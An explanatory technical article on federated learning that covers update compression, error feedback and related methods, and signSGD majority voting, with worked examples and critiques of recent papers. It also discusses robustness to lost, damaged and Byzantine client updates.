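# Communication compression and corrupted updates in federated learning

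## How federated learning works and how an update can go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called the update. The server combines the updates and sends the improved model back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but also private and bulky. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple has used it for its own keyboard and "Hey Siri", and the MELLODDY consortium has used it for drug discovery.

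The server never receives the clients' data, so it depends entirely on the updates they send. Clients usually compress these updates to save bandwidth. Some updates never reach the server, some arrive damaged, and some come from a client whose owner wants to spoil the model. Compression, loss, damage and sabotage all change what the model learns.

### One round of federated averaging

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and training takes many small steps in the direction that lowers it. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard method, spreads these steps over many clients and proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a typical round:

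1. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Those clients download the current model, $x^{(t)}$.
3. Client $i$ trains the model on its own data for several steps, arrives at a new model $x_i$, and computes its update $\Delta_i = x_i - x^{(t)}$.
4. The clients send their updates. Once enough have arrived, the server may stop waiting for the rest.
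5. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the model.

Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, write the last step as

$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \frac{\sum_{i \in S} p_i \Delta_i}{\sum_{i \in S} p_i}$$

where $S$ is the set of clients that took part and $p_i$ is the weight of client $i$, commonly its number of training examples. Suppose one client has 300 examples and wants to raise a certain parameter by 0.4, while another has 100 examples and wants to lower it by 0.4. The parameter rises by 0.2. If the smaller client's message goes missing, the denominator falls from 400 to 300 and the parameter rises by the full 0.4.

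A client could instead send a gradient after every step, but this would take many more messages. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, and phone processors so fast that computation took almost no time by comparison. They therefore had each client do more computation per message. In one experiment, they divided images of handwritten digits evenly among 100 clients and trained a small neural network to 99% accuracy. This took 626 rounds when each client sent one gradient per round, but only 20 when each client took about 300 local steps per round.

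Local steps help less when the clients' data differ, which is called heterogeneity. When McMahan and colleagues sorted the same images so that most clients held only two of the ten digits, 300 local steps reduced the number of rounds needed from 483 to 229, and one setting with five local steps needed 1,000, about twice as many as with no extra steps. This happens because training moves each client's model toward one that suits its own data, and the longer a client trains alone, the further its model moves from the others. Wang and colleagues call this client drift. It is not inevitable. On Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaking role, local training cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41, a larger reduction than when the same lines were shuffled evenly among clients. McMahan and colleagues guessed that the extra local steps helped because a few roles had a lot of text.

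Theorists measure heterogeneity by how far the clients' gradients lie from their average. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) uses the common assumption that the mean squared distance over the honest clients is at most $G^2 + B^2\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is their average gradient and $G$ and $B$ are constants. If both constants were zero, all honest clients would have the same gradient, and any odd update would be suspect. With real data they are not zero, so an odd update may come from an honest client with unusual data.

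### Many phones or a few organisations

Researchers distinguish cross-device from cross-silo federated learning. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that there can be up to ten billion of them, of which a round uses perhaps 50 to 5,000. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a model, and the server should expect 5% or more of the clients in a round to drop out. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that are almost always online and can join every round. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) still places the most prominent production systems in the cross-device setting.

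The difference matters for compression because an organisation that takes part in every round can record what its last message left out and add it to the next one, a technique called error feedback. A phone that takes part only once can't use this technique because it sends no later message.

### Why clients compress their updates

Local training reduces the number of messages but not their size. An uncompressed update contains one number for each model parameter, and at 32 bits each number takes 4 bytes. The table compares the digit classifier from the 2016 experiments with two common sizes of language model, both at the upload speed McMahan and colleagues assumed and at 1 gigabit per second.

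| Parameters | Size of one update | Upload at 1 megabyte/s | Upload at 1 gigabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 million | 6.7 MB | 7 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 7 billion | 28 GB | 7.8 hours | 3.7 minutes |
| 70 billion | 280 GB | 3.2 days | 37 minutes |

These figures are per client and per round, so twenty organisations training the largest model would send the server 5.6 terabytes each round. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, call 280 GB per client plainly infeasible. They propose freezing the model and training only small matrices added to it, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a 7-billion-parameter model, they estimate that each client would then send about 168 million numbers, or 670 MB, which is about 1/42 of the full update. Compression can shrink this further, and it is the main remedy when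 clients have to train the whole model.

Most researchers compress the upload but not the download. Avent and colleagues give two reasons for this. Clients' uploads are generally slower than their downloads, and the server averages many uploads, which evens out some of the error. Wang and colleagues point out that compression achieves little where encoding time and the fixed delay on each message outweigh the time spent sending bits. For a 28 GB message on the lines in the table, both are small compared with the transfer time.

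### Two classes of compressor

A compressor is a rule $C$ that replaces a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers with a shorter message, from which the server rebuilds an approximation $C(x)$. The usual measure of the error is its squared norm, $\|C(x)-x\|^2$, the sum of the squared errors in all coordinates. *EF-BV* (Condat, Yi and Richtárik, 2022) describes the two classes of compressors that most of the theory uses.

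An unbiased compressor makes random choices, and its result is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x)] = x, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|C(x)-x\|^2 \le \omega\|x\|^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choices. A compressor with $\omega = 0$ loses nothing. Because $\omega$ has no upper limit, the error in a single message can be much larger than the update itself.

A contractive compressor may be wrong on average, but its expected squared error is always smaller than the squared norm of the update:

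$$\mathbb{E}\|C(x)-x\|^2 \le (1-\delta)\|x\|^2, \qquad 0 < \delta \le 1$$

Here a larger $\delta$ is better, and $\delta = 1$ means no loss. Condat and colleagues write $\alpha$ instead of $\delta$, while *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues, 2020) uses $\delta$ for what is $1/\delta$ here, so its value grows with the amount of compression.

Random-k is the standard unbiased example. The client keeps $k$ of the $d$ coordinates at random, multiplies them by $d/k$ and drops the rest. Each coordinate is kept with probability $k/d$, so the scaling makes the expected value of the compressed update equal to the original update. Random-k has $\omega = d/k - 1$, which is 99 when a client sends one coordinate in a hundred. Top-k keeps the $k$ coordinates largest in absolute value, without scaling them, and is contractive with $\delta = k/d$. The dropped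 coordinates are the smallest, so their share of the squared norm is at most their share of the count, $1 - k/d$.

For example, a client might have the update (4, 2, 1, 1), whose squared norm is 22, but be allowed to send only one coordinate. Top-1 always sends (4, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 6. Random-1 sends (16, 0, 0, 0), (0, 8, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 4) with equal probability. These average to (4, 2, 1, 1), but the expected squared error is 66. Top-1 is much closer in any one round, but if the update stays the same, it never sends the last three coordinates.

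Stochastic rounding keeps every coordinate but uses fewer bits for each. The client rounds each number up or down to a neighbouring point on a coarse grid, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. If the grid contains only 0 and 1, the client sends 0.3 as 1 with probability 0.3 and as 0 otherwise. The average is 0.3, although each message is off by at least 0.3. The grid points need not be evenly spaced. Horváth (2022), in *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning*, rounds to powers of two, so that 2.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.75 and 4 with probability 0.25. This cuts each number from 32 bits to 9 with $\omega$ of only 1/8, and would reduce the 280 GB update to about 79 GB.

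Unbiased errors tend to cancel when the server averages the clients' updates. Condat and colleagues show that the factor $\omega$ falls to $\omega/n$ in the average if $n$ clients make their random choices independently. For example, if a thousand clients each hold the value 0.3 and round it to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise, about 300 of them send a 1, and the server's average is within 0.03 of the true value about 95% of the time. Adding more clients does not remove bias. If they all drop the same small coordinate, the server receives zero for it.

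In practice, biased compressors such as top-k still tend to do better, which *Beyond Communication Overhead* (2025) attributes to their retaining more of the original vector. The theoretical guarantees don't reflect this advantage. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) converts an unbiased compressor into a contractive one with $\delta = 1/(\omega+1)$ by dividing its output by $\omega + 1$. For random-k, this undoes the scaling and gives $\delta = k/d$, the same as for top-k. But top-k loses as much as this guarantee allows only when all coordinates are equally large. In the example above, it lost 27% of the squared norm, while the guarantee allowed 75%. Beznosikov and colleagues constructed an example in which training diverges when several clients use a biased compressor without correction, and they proved that error feedback restores convergence for a broad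 class of problems.

### Missing, damaged and hostile updates

Compression distorts an update on purpose, and $\omega$ or $\delta$ limits the distortion. The failures below come with no such limit.

An update may not arrive because the phone loses its connection, its owner starts using it, or the client is so slow that the server closes the round without it. Federated averaging uses the updates that do arrive, and servers often select more clients than they need. Random losses would mainly make the average noisier, but losses are often not random. McMahan and colleagues observed that speakers of American and British English will probably charge their phones at different times, and Avent and colleagues warn of similar distortions between day-shift and night-shift workers. When one group's updates go missing more often, the average shifts towards the other groups.

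An update may also be damaged by accident. Interference on a wireless link or a faulty memory chip can flip bits. Errors can enter the data before training, too. In 2019, Avent and colleagues gave the examples of software that inverts the pixels of an image and users who mislabel their data by mistake. Such errors are hard to trace because the server cannot look at the raw data. The researchers left open how much noise plain federated averaging tolerates.

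Ordinary network software uses checksums to catch most transmission damage. The sender computes a checksum, a short number, from the bits of the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the two numbers differ. The sender then normally transmits the message again, but if no clean copy arrives before the round closes, the server loses that update. In rare cases, a garbled message's checksum still matches and the receiver accepts it. More importantly, checksums cannot detect damage that occurred before the sender computed them, because they then match the faulty update. Some experimental wireless systems don't use checksums. Their clients transmit analogue signals at the same moment and the signals add up in the air, so the receiver has no separate messages to check.

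Checksums don't catch hostile updates, because the attacker computes a valid checksum for whatever it sends. Byzantine clients are those that may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. Gupta and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attackers know the algorithm, see all messages between the server and the honest clients, and work together. A single such attacker can set a plain average to any value. Suppose $n$ clients have equal weight and the updates of the other $n-1$ add up to $s$. To make the average $v$, the attacker sends $nv - s$. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a minority of clients cannot move far, such as the median of each coordinate.

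Defences built for attackers also work against accidents, though Avent and colleagues suspect that many would need too much computation for everyday use. They also point out that these defences can conflict with privacy. Many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, which makes it hard to reject a bad one. Even when the server can see each update, it still has to distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

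Clients can use the same procedure to learn human preferences. Each client trains on its own users' judgements about which of two responses is better. The updates go either into a shared reward model, which scores responses by how much people would like them, or straight into the language model. A lost, distorted or malicious update can change whose preferences the model reflects, and Jiang and colleagues warn that an attacker's update may be statistically indistinguishable from that of an honest client whose users have rare but genuine preferences.

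## Sending only the largest coordinates, with error feedback

A client using top-k sparsification must send the position of each coordinate as well as its value. With 4 bytes for each position and 4 for each value, sending 1% of the coordinates shrinks the 28 GB update of a 7-billion-parameter model to 560 MB. Horváth found that, on quadratic problems and logistic regression, keeping the five largest coordinates of a gradient preserved three to five times as much of its squared norm as keeping five random ones.

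Error feedback makes up for the coordinates that top-k leaves out. The two are still combined in SparseLoCo, the method used to train the language model Covenant-72B. Error feedback also corrects for the errors of cruder schemes that send one bit per coordinate.

### The algorithm and a worked example

Each client $i$ keeps a vector of stored errors, $e_i$, which is as long as the update and starts at zero. In every round it takes its new update $\Delta_i$ and does three things:

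1. It adds the stored errors to the update: $p_i = \Delta_i + e_i$.
2. It sends $C(p_i)$, the $k$ largest coordinates of the sum.
3. It stores what it did not send: $e_i \leftarrow p_i - C(p_i)$.

The server averages the messages as usual.

Suppose a client's update is always (5, 2, −1) and it may send one number per round. Without error feedback it sends 5 on the first coordinate forever, and the server never learns that the other two exist. With error feedback the rounds go like this:

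| Round | Update plus stored errors | Client sends | Client stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, −1) | 5 on the first coordinate | (0, 2, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 4, −2) | 5 on the first | (0, 4, −2) |
| 3 | (5, 6, −3) | 6 on the second | (5, 0, −3) |
| 4 | (10, 2, −4) | 10 on the first | (0, 2, −4) |
| 5 | (5, 4, −5) | −5 on the third | (5, 4, 0) |

In round 5 the first and third entries tie in size, and the client here sends the third. By then it has sent a total of (20, 6, −5), while its updates add up to (25, 10, −5). The difference, (5, 4, 0), is in its memory. The total sent plus the memory always equals the sum of the updates. Since the memory stays limited while that sum keeps growing, the average message approaches (5, 2, −1).

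The drawback of error feedback is delay. The −5 sent in round 5 combines five rounds of updates, and the client computed the oldest of them on a model that has since changed four times. The delay does no harm in this example because the update never changes. In real training the update does change, so proving the guarantees requires showing that old updates do not harm training.

### What the guarantees assume

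The standard result comes from Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018), in *Sparsified SGD with Memory*. They proved that training with top-k or random-k converges at the same rate as uncompressed training, provided that the errors go into a memory. Their proof follows an imaginary model $y$, which is the real model plus the average of everything the $n$ clients have stored:

$$y^{(t)} = x^{(t)} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} e_i^{(t)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y^{(t+1)} = y^{(t)} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \Delta_i^{(t)}$$

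The imaginary model moves by the full average update, as if nobody had compressed anything. The one flaw is that clients compute their updates at $x$ instead of $y$, so compression can do harm only through the distance between the two models. That distance has a limit. If no update is longer than $M$, a contractive compressor with constant $\delta$ keeps each client's memory below

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\delta}}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\,M$$

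For a client that sends 1% of its coordinates, this is about 200 times $M$, but the updates themselves shrink with the learning rate (the size of each training step). In the proof, the damage shrinks faster than the learning rate, so late in training it is negligible compared with the ordinary noise from sampling data. "The same rate" therefore describes long training runs, and training may still be slower at the start.

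The convergence proofs rely on strict assumptions. *Qsparse-local-SGD* (2019) notes that the 2018 proof for top-k covers centralized training, not training across many clients, and assumes strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, unlike those of neural networks. Its own analysis covers distributed training with several local steps, but assumes that all gradients stay below a fixed size. Even a simple quadratic loss violates this assumption if the parameters can move far enough. The assumption also hides the problem of heterogeneity, because it limits how much two clients' gradients can differ.

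Richtárik, Sokolov and Fatkhullin removed the bound on gradients in 2021 with a method they called EF21. As Descours, Deroose and Ramon (2025), in *Gradient Projection onto Historical Descent Directions for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning*, describe it, the client compresses the difference between its current gradient and the direction it used last time. Client and server both keep a running estimate $g_i$ of the client's gradient and correct it with each message:

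$$g_i^{(t+1)} = g_i^{(t)} + C\big(\nabla f_i(x^{(t+1)}) - g_i^{(t)}\big)$$

where $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of client $i$'s loss. Take the client from the table again, with a gradient of (5, 2, −1) and an estimate that starts at zero. It sends 5 in the first round, 2 in the second and −1 in the third. From then on the server's estimate is exact and the client has nothing left to send, whereas under classical error feedback the messages would go on jumping between 5, 6 and 10.

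For smooth losses, convex or not, the squared gradient norm under EF21 falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, without assuming any limit on the size of gradients or on how much clients differ. The main theorem does assume that every client participates in every round and computes exact gradients on all of its data. These conditions are feasible for training across a few hospitals but not across phones.

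Descours and colleagues extend the idea of reusing old directions. Each client sends one number for the part of its new gradient that lies along the average of its recent directions, and compresses only the rest. On two small image classifiers, they report up to eight times less communication than existing methods at comparable accuracy. They still use error feedback with top-k and other biased compressors.

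### Phones that take part only once

Phones that take part only once can't use ordinary error feedback, so *FetchSGD* (Rothchild and colleagues, 2020) moves the stored error to the server. The server can't store what it never received, and the full gradient is too much data for a phone to send. Each phone therefore sends a Count Sketch, a small table that roughly summarises the whole gradient.

The table has several rows, each with far fewer cells than the gradient has coordinates. In each row, a fixed random rule assigns every coordinate to a cell and gives it a plus or minus sign, and the phone adds the signed values that land in the same cell. To estimate a coordinate, the server looks up its cell in each row, undoes the sign and takes the median over the rows. Suppose that in one row the first and third coordinates of (5, 2, −1) share a cell, with signs plus and minus. The cell then holds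 5 + 1 = 6, so the estimates from this row are 6 for the first coordinate and −6 for the third. Other rows group the coordinates differently, so the median removes most of these errors. The server recovers large coordinates well, but its estimates of small ones are dominated by the other values in their cells.

Because every cell is a sum, adding the tables of two phones gives exactly the table of their summed gradients. The server can therefore do the bookkeeping of error feedback inside the sketch. Let $S^t$ be the average of the sketches that arrive in round $t$, $S_e^t$ the server's sketch of stored errors, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\mathcal{S}$ the operation that makes a sketch and $\mathcal{U}$ the one that estimates a vector from it. The server computes

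$$\Delta^t = \text{Top-}k\big(\mathcal{U}(\eta S^t + S_e^t)\big), \qquad S_e^{t+1} = \eta S^t + S_e^t - \mathcal{S}(\Delta^t)$$

and subtracts $\Delta^t$ from the model. The phones store nothing. A weak signal that a thousand phones share can now reach the model, although no single phone would have ranked it among its largest coordinates.

The sketch works only if there are large coordinates to find. Rothchild and colleagues proved that it matches the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate of uncompressed training if, at every step, some coordinate holds at least a share $\tau$ of the squared norm of the gradient, momentum and stored error combined. Compression adds a term to their bound that falls faster, as $1/T$, but grows with $1/\tau^2$. If the largest coordinate holds 1% of the squared norm, $1/\tau^2$ is 10,000. Under a milder assumption, that large coordinates appear somewhere in a sum of several consecutive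 gradients, the proven rate drops to $1/T^{1/3}$ and the server needs several error sketches, though the experiments used only one.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on conversations split among 17,568 clients, each of which took part once. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Uncompressed training reached 14.9. The sketch reached 15.8 with 7.3 times less total traffic, while top-k without stored errors reached 17.1 with 7.1 times less. Top-k cut uploads 248-fold and the sketch cut them 100-fold, so each sketch client uploaded about two and a half times as much as a top-k client. Top-k lost this advantage in the downloads, because clients with different data chose different coordinates and the combined update that the server returned was no longer sparse. In a test where each client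 had five images of a single class, the combined update became almost fully dense.

Horváth proposed a remedy that needs no memory on either side. The client sends its top-k coordinates plus an unbiased compression of the remainder. For (5, 2, −1), it would send the 5 and, with equal probability, either 4 on the second coordinate or −2 on the third. The message is correct on average, so the client doesn't have to save anything for a later round. However, the client sends more numbers, and random compression again adds noise, though only to the part that top-k left out.

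### Clients whose stored errors disagree

Organisations that join every round can use ordinary error feedback, but differences in their data create another problem. Suppose three clients train a model with two parameters, and at the best shared model their updates are (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). These updates cancel, so without compression the model would stay there. Now suppose each client sends only its largest coordinate, with error feedback. In the first round the clients send 4 on the first coordinate, 3 on the second and −3 on the second. The second coordinate cancels, and the average moves the first parameter by 4/3. In the next round the first client sends 4 again, while the other two each send −4, the sum of their unsent −2 and their new −2. The average moves the first parameter back by 4/3. This cycle repeats as long as the updates stay about the same. Error feedback keeps the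 model from drifting away, but the model settles only if the learning rate falls.

Gu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Compression May Hurt Generalization* that when clients have identical data, each client's update approaches zero as the model converges, and so does the compression error. With heterogeneous data, the updates cancel out in the average but remain large individually, so clients keep compressing large vectors until training ends.

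One remedy is to compress a quantity that shrinks to zero as training settles. SCALLION and SCAFCOM do this by building on SCAFFOLD, an earlier method against client drift. In SCAFFOLD, each client keeps a control variate, a running record of its typical gradient, and the server keeps the average of these records. During local training the client subtracts its own record from its gradient and adds the server's, so that it moves in roughly the common direction. SCALLION and SCAFCOM have the client compress the change relative to its record. In the example above, once the three records equal (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3), these changes are zero and the model stops moving. SCALLION works with unbiased compressors, while SCAFCOM adds momentum so that it can use biased ones such as top-k. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous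 Data*, report that both have convergence guarantees for arbitrary heterogeneity.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless object to this whole family of methods because of the memory they need. Error feedback requires each client to keep a buffer with one number for every parameter, even if the client sends only a few coordinates. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 32 bits per number, the buffer takes another 28 GB, and a control variate adds 28 GB more. They think compression often moves the bottleneck from the network to the device.

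Their alternative, SSF, restricts each round of training to a new random subspace with $r$ dimensions instead of $d$. All clients generate the same subspace from a shared seed and send only $r$ numbers per vector. The introduction describes correction without full-size auxiliary states, but according to the method section, SSF still keeps full-size control variates in ordinary computer memory and loads only the small projections onto the graphics processor. This saves graphics memory, which is scarcer, but the saving is smaller than the introduction suggests. An error buffer could also be kept in ordinary memory between rounds.

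The objection is strongest when clients train the entire model. A client that trains only LoRA matrices needs a buffer no larger than those matrices, which take up about 670 MB in Jiang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter example.

### What recent experiments found

*FedSparQ* (Medjadji, Alawadi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed $k$ with a threshold that follows the size of the updates. The client adds its stored errors to its update and computes the average absolute value of the coordinates. The new threshold is 90% of the old threshold plus 10% of this average, and the client sends every coordinate that reaches it, rounded to 16 bits. Each coordinate takes 6 bytes, 4 for the position and 2 for the value. Local training penalizes moving far from the shared model (FedProx), and the server adds a little momentum.

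They tested it with three clients on small image datasets, first with the classes spread evenly across the clients and then unevenly. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and the upload size for the CIFAR-10 run with evenly spread classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 upload | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven | Fashion-MNIST, even | Fashion-MNIST, uneven |
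|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, uncompressed | 4.69 GB | 62.3% | 54.5% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| FedSparQ | 0.47 GB | 64.9% | 66.3% | 91.2% | 87.3% |
| 16-bit quantization | 2.25 GB | 63.0% | 54.7% | 89.4% | 90.6% |
| Top 10% | 0.32 GB | 62.9% | 54.8% | 90.5% | 85.6% |
| Random 10% | 0.30 GB | 55.2% | 44.4% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

FedSparQ cut uploads tenfold on CIFAR-10, about 5.5-fold on Fashion-MNIST and 16-fold on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At 6 bytes per coordinate, that means clients sent roughly 7%, 12% and 4% of their coordinates, respectively.

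The accuracies are harder to interpret. On unevenly split CIFAR-10, FedSparQ beat uncompressed training by 12 points and did better than on evenly mixed data, which should be easier. FedSparQ also uses FedProx and server momentum, and the experiments don't test the parts separately, so the gain may not come from compression. All the CIFAR-10 scores are low for the network used, ResNet-18, which normally exceeds 90% when trained in one place. On unevenly split Fashion-MNIST, plain 16-bit quantization beat FedSparQ by more than three points, and even random selection did better than FedSparQ.

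The paper also contradicts itself about which errors the client stores. In the pseudocode, the client stores only the rounding error of the coordinates it sent and sets the entries for all dropped coordinates to zero, so the dropped values are permanently lost. In the convergence proof, the client keeps those values. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they tested an adaptive threshold with hardly any error feedback, and the results provide little evidence about the technique.

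Gu and colleagues asked whether compression changes the kind of solution that training finds. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the model's parameters raise the loss quickly, and flat if they barely affect it. Models at flat minima tend to generalize better to unseen data. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. On Fashion-MNIST with evenly mixed data, this eigenvalue was 7.56 without compression, 8.36 with 8-bit quantization, 8.50 when clients sent the top quarter of coordinates, and 8.82 with 4-bit quantization.

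Compression made the minima sharper by up to 17%, but uneven data had a much larger effect. With very uneven data, the eigenvalue was 17.04 without compression and 17.78 with 8-bit quantization. This 4% increase is smaller than the 11% increase with even data, which does not fit the researchers' suggestion that compression does more harm when data are uneven.

The evidence that sharper minima lead to worse generalization is even weaker. The accuracy tables omit uncompressed training, so they can only be used to compare compressors with each other. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients that each held one class, FedAvg reached 68.6% with 4-bit quantization and 68.4% with 8-bit, although 4-bit had produced the sharper minimum on Fashion-MNIST. Top-k did much worse, at 62.7% when clients sent a quarter of their coordinates and 57.5% when they sent a tenth. But these clients used no error feedback, so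 the values top-k dropped were lost, and the low accuracy may reflect that missing information as much as sharp minima.

As a remedy, they propose sharpness-aware minimization, in which each client first moves the model a small step uphill on the loss and then uses the gradient at that point, which steers training toward flatter regions. The uphill step requires the direction that increases the loss over all clients' data, which the server helps clients estimate with a small synthetic dataset built from the first 30 rounds of the shared model. This raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.6%, and accuracy still reached 62.4% when the researchers halved the number of local steps to offset the extra computation. Some of the accuracy lost to heavy sparsification can therefore be recovered, but whether error feedback would recover the same part remains untested.

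### Which clients lose the most

Compression can affect clients unequally. Some schemes compress the server's reply as well as the uploads, so the server must choose among the coordinates it receives. If it keeps the $k$ largest overall, clients with small updates may contribute nothing. Han, Wang and Leung (2020), in *Adaptive Gradient Sparsification for Efficient Federated Learning*, warned that this could bias the model toward the other clients. Their server instead takes the same number of top coordinates from every client, as many as fit into $k$ distinct positions, and fills any remaining positions with the largest coordinates left. This guarantees each of $N$ clients at least $k/N$ coordinates, rounded down. With 100 clients and a $k$ of 1,000, that is ten each, but if $k$ is smaller than the number of clients, the guarantee is zero. If the server leaves out a client's coordinate,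 the client keeps it in its stored errors and can send it again later.

Clients also differ in link speed. If all clients are to finish uploading together, one with a 1-megabit line can send only a fifth as many coordinates as one with a 5-megabit line. FedCG therefore sets each client's compression by its bandwidth and computing speed. Masud, Jahin and Hasan (2025), in *HeteRo-Select*, argue that this penalises the wrong clients, because those with the most under-represented data often have the slowest links. If so, the server would receive the most heavily compressed updates from the clients whose data is rarest.

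They assume this correlation, which is plausible for, say, rural phones, but they neither present nor cite data from real networks to support it. In the main experiments, each client's bandwidth is a random draw between 1 and 5 megabits per second, unrelated to its data. The correlation appears only in a stress test, where they created it by giving the slowest links to the clients with the highest loss.

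HeteRo-Select scores each selected client by its loss, how far its last update pointed away from the average, and how rarely and how long ago it took part. Clients with higher scores may send more coordinates, and bandwidth only caps the number. On CIFAR-10, HeteRo-Select reached 70% accuracy in 2,906 simulated seconds, compared with the 5,170 reported in FedCG's own paper. Little of this gain comes from varying the compression between clients. When Masud and colleagues gave all clients the same compression and changed nothing else, training took 86 rounds instead of 83 and peak accuracy fell from 73.0% to 72.2%, based on one run of each version.

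In the stress test, also a single run, the method needed one extra round to reach 70% accuracy. The researchers credit error feedback, which lets a client store the coordinates that a slow link can't carry and send them later. Part of what it stores is lost, because the client shrinks its stored errors by 3 to 15% each time it takes part. The researchers did not run FedCG under the same conditions, so the test does not show how much harm bandwidth-based compression would do. They also reported only overall accuracy, which could hold steady while the model got worse for the clients with rare data.

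## Sending one bit per coordinate, signSGD with majority vote

Top-k sends a few coordinates precisely. A client can also do the opposite and send every coordinate, but only its sign, which takes one bit. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, combined these signs by voting. Each round has three steps:

1. Each client computes a gradient $g_i$ on a batch of its data and sends the sign of every coordinate, +1 or −1.
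2. For each coordinate, the server adds up the signs and returns the sign of the total.
3. Every client moves each parameter by a fixed step $\eta$ against the majority sign.

In symbols, the new model is

$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i}\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\Big)$$

Clients vote after every gradient, so the method has no local steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each client sends 875 MB per vote instead of 28 GB, a 32-fold reduction. Sending the top 1% of coordinates takes 560 MB, but majority vote also compresses the server's reply to one bit per coordinate.

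The same rule limits any one client's influence. Suppose five clients have gradients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and −1,000 for some parameter. The average is about −200, but the vote is four to one for a positive sign. A hostile client can change the result only where the others are almost evenly split. But an honest client with good reason for a large gradient also gets just one vote.

### The chance that a vote fails

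Bernstein and colleagues proved a limit on how often the majority gets a coordinate wrong. Let $M$ be the number of clients and $\alpha$ the share of them that send inverted signs, which must be below one half. Let $S = |g|/\sigma$ be the signal-to-noise ratio, where $g$ is the true gradient for that coordinate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one client's estimate of it. Then

$$P(\text{vote fails}) \le \frac{1}{(1-2\alpha)\sqrt{M}\,S}$$

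With 100 clients and $S = 1$, the limit is 0.1 if no clients invert their signs, about 0.17 if 20% do, and 0.5 if 40% do. Lowering the limit to 0.1 when 40% invert their signs would take 2,500 clients in total.

The proof begins with a single honest client and assumes that the noise in its gradient has one peak and is symmetric around the true value. An inequality that Gauss published in 1823 limits the chance of a wrong sign to $1/2 - S/(2\sqrt{3})$ when the signal-to-noise ratio $S$ is at most about 1.15. At $S = 1$ this is 0.21. An honest client is therefore more likely to send the correct sign than the wrong one, however weak the signal is.

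The next step is to count correct votes. If honest clients are right with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, clients that invert their signs are right with probability $1/2 - \varepsilon$. The expected number of correct votes is $M/2 + (1-2\alpha)M\varepsilon$, with variance $M(1/4 - \varepsilon^2)$. In the example with 20% hostile clients, the average is at least 67 correct votes, with a standard deviation of about 4. The vote fails only if 50 or fewer are correct. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, puts the chance of this at no more than 1/19. Simplifying this bound to a formula in $S$ loosens it to 1/6.

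Actual failure rates can be far lower than the formula's upper bound. If the noise is Gaussian and 40 of 100 clients are hostile, the vote gets the sign of a coordinate with $S = 1$ wrong about 4% of the time, while the bound is 50%.

The bound is uninformative for weak signals. With 100 honest clients and $S = 0.05$, it gives a failure probability of at most 2, which is true of any probability. Signals are usually weak. When Bernstein and colleagues trained a small image classifier, every coordinate had fallen below $S = 1.15$ by about the 40th pass through the data. The convergence proof still works because a wrong vote reduces progress in proportion to $|g|$. Multiplying the bound by $|g|$ cancels the $|g|$ in $S$ and leaves $\sigma/((1-2\alpha)\sqrt{M})$, so coordinates with almost random votes do limited damage. To shrink $\sigma$, the proof uses batches as large as the number of rounds,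 so a run of 10,000 rounds would need 10,000 examples per client in every round.

The proof also assumes rather weak attackers. An attacker may multiply its gradient by anything, but must choose the multipliers before seeing the gradient. It can therefore rescale, randomise or invert its gradient. Rescaling does not change the signs, and inverting does the most harm. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who see their gradients and cooperate could control the vote.

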